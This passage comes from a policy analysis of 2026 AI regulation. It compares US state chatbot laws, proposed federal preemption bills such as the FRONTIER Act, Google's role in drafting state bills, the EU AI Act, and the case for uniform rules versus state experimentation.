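States passed more AI laws after the order. Early in the 2026 legislative sessions, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and the total later rose to nearly 126. By June, 11 states had chatbot laws, and all but California and New York had passed theirs since the order. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes these laws as broadly similar. Both Republican and Democratic legislators introduced the bills. In Illinois, legislators almost unanimously approved a bill to make developers of the most advanced models hire independent auditors. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent".

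Legislators became less ambitious about regulating bias. Several governors had vetoed or blocked broad bills that they thought too burdensome, and states turned to narrower ones. Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026 and enacted a revised version. Trump's order had criticised the original Act without naming it, but the state's own governor and businesses had also pressed for changes, so it is hard to tell how much the order contributed.

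### What Congress and the White House have proposed

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Leading members of both parties also criticised it.

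Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). According to PRIA, a service that analyses bills, states could no longer create new duties for developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws, and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

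The FRONTIER Act would replace the patchwork of rules about how developers manage severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. It would change little for companion chatbots. Washington could keep its hourly notice, and California could keep its alerts to parents.

In September, three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a broader bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. How many chatbot rules the bill would displace depends on a definition that nobody outside the talks had seen.

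The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, it announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments don't preempt any state law, but they could make practice more uniform if the six companies' auditors all apply the same standards. A state might also one day accept such an audit as evidence that a provider took reasonable measures.

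Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. To prepare for reintroduction or a late vote, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature.

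Trump and the Democrats could strike a bargain, because he wants to limit state laws and many of them want stronger federal ones. Child safety may be the easiest subject on which to agree a federal minimum. But it may also be the hardest on which to agree to bar stricter state laws, because Democrats would have to ask states such as Washington and California to give up protections, and Trump's order instructed the advisers drafting his proposal to leave child safety laws alone.

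### How Google helped shape state bills

States can also end up with similar laws because their legislators work from similar drafts. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with the one Oregon had just passed. The six had the same structure as Oregon's but were more favourable to companies:

- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could include popular ones from Google and Meta.
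- They restricted lawsuits, and the strictest let only the state attorney general enforce the law.
- They limited when the rules for minors would apply. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only minors who held an account.

Google supported the chatbot bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that by September some states had enacted bills that exempt a majority of the most popular chatbots. NPR traces many of the 2026 bills to California's first companion chatbot law, which consumer advocates consider friendly to the industry.

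Google did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions, so the fullest reply to the critics comes from the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI. Its vice president, Koustubh Bagchi, had not seen any model bill but said that Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual clauses with legislators. The group itself objected to the clauses on minors, arguing that Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. Business groups also argue that letting individuals sue encourages frivolous claims. Google also has a financial reason to want one text, which is cheaper to comply with than six.

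Critics think the drafts would entrench weak rules. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a campaign group, warned that legislators would believe they had solved the problem while minors remained unprotected. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition doubted that every attorney general has enough staff to enforce the laws alone. He also called the age clauses a "technical loophole", because a company could have good reason to think a user was a child and still avoid the rules.

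Google has a direct stake in the dispute over lawsuits. NPR counted at least 75 suits against AI developers over harm from chatbots. In one, the family of Jonathan Gavalas is suing Google. Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide after developing a relationship with the company's Gemini chatbot. Google replied that AI models are imperfect and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. Legislators can learn from a company in this position how chatbots work, but they have good reason to get a second opinion on clauses about liability.

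Five of the six states had chatbot laws by September, but Google did not get everything it might have wanted. Colorado's law covers general assistants, and Hawaii's has no exemption for business chatbots. Campaigners have also offered legislators a rival template, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which consumer groups in states including California, Georgia, Oregon and Texas support. It treats chatbots as products, whose makers are often legally liable for defects.

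States can achieve lasting uniformity by adopting a shared draft law. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings, first appeared in 1952, and within about 15 years every state except Louisiana had adopted it. The American Law Institute and the Uniform Law Commission, two bodies of legal experts, wrote it, so no single company controlled the text. No equivalent body drafts chatbot laws. Even if one did, states could later amend their versions, and their courts could interpret the same words differently.

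### The EU AI Act as a single regional law

Countries can make their rules much more uniform by giving up the power to amend them individually, as the EU AI Act shows. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states. It needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 member governments together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government could veto it.

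On most of the subjects it covers, the Act sets both the minimum and the maximum that a member state can require. A state can't add its own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it. The Act lets countries pass laws that protect workers better, for example, or limit police use of live facial recognition more strictly. It doesn't cover military or national security uses.

The EU AI Act has the same text in every member state, but no single regulator enforces it. Each country appoints its own authorities and sets penalties within the Act's limits, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Authorities in two countries could disagree about whether it is "obvious" to users that a chatbot is an AI. The EU's Court of Justice can settle such disagreements, an advantage over the Uniform Commercial Code, but a case can take years to reach it.

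The Act also depends on technical standards for much of its detail. It sets broad requirements for accuracy and human oversight in high-risk systems, and a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. The bodies that write those standards fell behind schedule, which is partly why the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

This harmonisation largely excludes speech, even though EU countries share a parliament and a court. The Digital Services Act sets rules for how platforms handle illegal content but leaves national law to define much of what is illegal. A provider could therefore comply fully with the AI Act and still need to treat Holocaust denial differently in different member states.

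### Technical standards and moral disagreements

Worldwide agreement on technical standards is common because such standards usually leave the political choice open. ISO and the IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, publish voluntary standards, including one on managing AI. The IEEE, an engineers' association, published a standard for online age checks in 2024. Such a standard can define how to check a user's age without specifying what a 15-year-old may read. Colorado and Georgia could accept the same method and keep different rules for minors.

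Governments agree on speech and morals much less often. When they negotiated the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, they agreed to criminalise hacking, computer fraud and sexual images of children. But some governments objected that banning racist material would violate free speech, so negotiators put the ban in a separate protocol in 2003, which the United States has not signed. Governments negotiating an AI treaty might likewise agree on rules about sexualised images like those Grok produced, but not on rules about criticism of governments.

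World trade law allows this disagreement and doesn't try to end it. The General Agreement on Trade in Services lets countries restrict imports to protect public morals or public order. In 2004, in a dispute that Antigua and Barbuda brought against American restrictions on online gambling, a World Trade Organization panel accepted that the meaning of public morals varies with a society's social, cultural, ethical and religious values. A country can therefore apply its own moral standards, provided it doesn't use the exception to favour its own companies.

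Treaties about AI have so far been general. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI when it opened in September 2024. It commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets each decide how to apply those principles to private companies and is too general for a provider to work out, for example, whether its model should mention the Thai king.

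The 2026 talks between the United States and China are even further from producing common behaviour rules. In September, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Both governments have an interest in preventing accidents, and they could cooperate on that without agreeing on what a chatbot should tell users about Taiwan.

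### Uniformity or local experiments?

The main arguments for uniform rules are cost and uncertainty. Trump's order claims that 50 different sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups. Part of the cost comes from not knowing what the rules will be, as with Colorado's late rulemaking. A single national rule would help if it were clear, but a vague one could leave start-ups just as uncertain.

Users can also benefit from uniform rules. A child's protection would no longer depend on which state they live in, and researchers could focus on testing compliance with one rule.

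The Massachusetts Attorney General and the other attorneys general call states "laboratories of democracy" whose laws have often become models for other states and for Congress. Companion chatbot laws have already spread this way. California state senator Steve Padilla told Tech Policy Press, in *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, that a state as large as California can set standards that influence the rest of the country. The attorneys general add that Congress has not acted, so blocking state laws now would remove protections without replacing them.

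Local rules are also easier to correct. Colorado passed its first AI Act in 2024 and replaced it two years later. Congress would probably have taken longer to fix a national law, and the flawed law would have applied in every state in the meantime. Some differences between states aren't mistakes, since voters in Illinois and Utah, for example, may want different things from AI therapy.

But differing state rules are useful as experiments only if somebody records the results. To learn whether Washington's hourly reminder works better than a three-hourly one, researchers would need to compare minors under each rule, for example by how long they use companion chatbots or how often they mistake the chatbots for people. None of the three statutes compared earlier sets up such a study. Providers could also unintentionally prevent the comparison if they show the hourly reminder to every minor in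 the country because one setting is simpler, since no group would then get the three-hourly reminder.

Congress could get some of the benefits of both approaches by setting a federal minimum now, paying for those comparisons, and deciding on a ceiling after several years of results. Companies would face different state rules in the meantime. The House draft of June 2026 would have reversed this order for laws on model development. It would have stopped the states from regulating it for three years, before most of their laws had been in force long enough to study.
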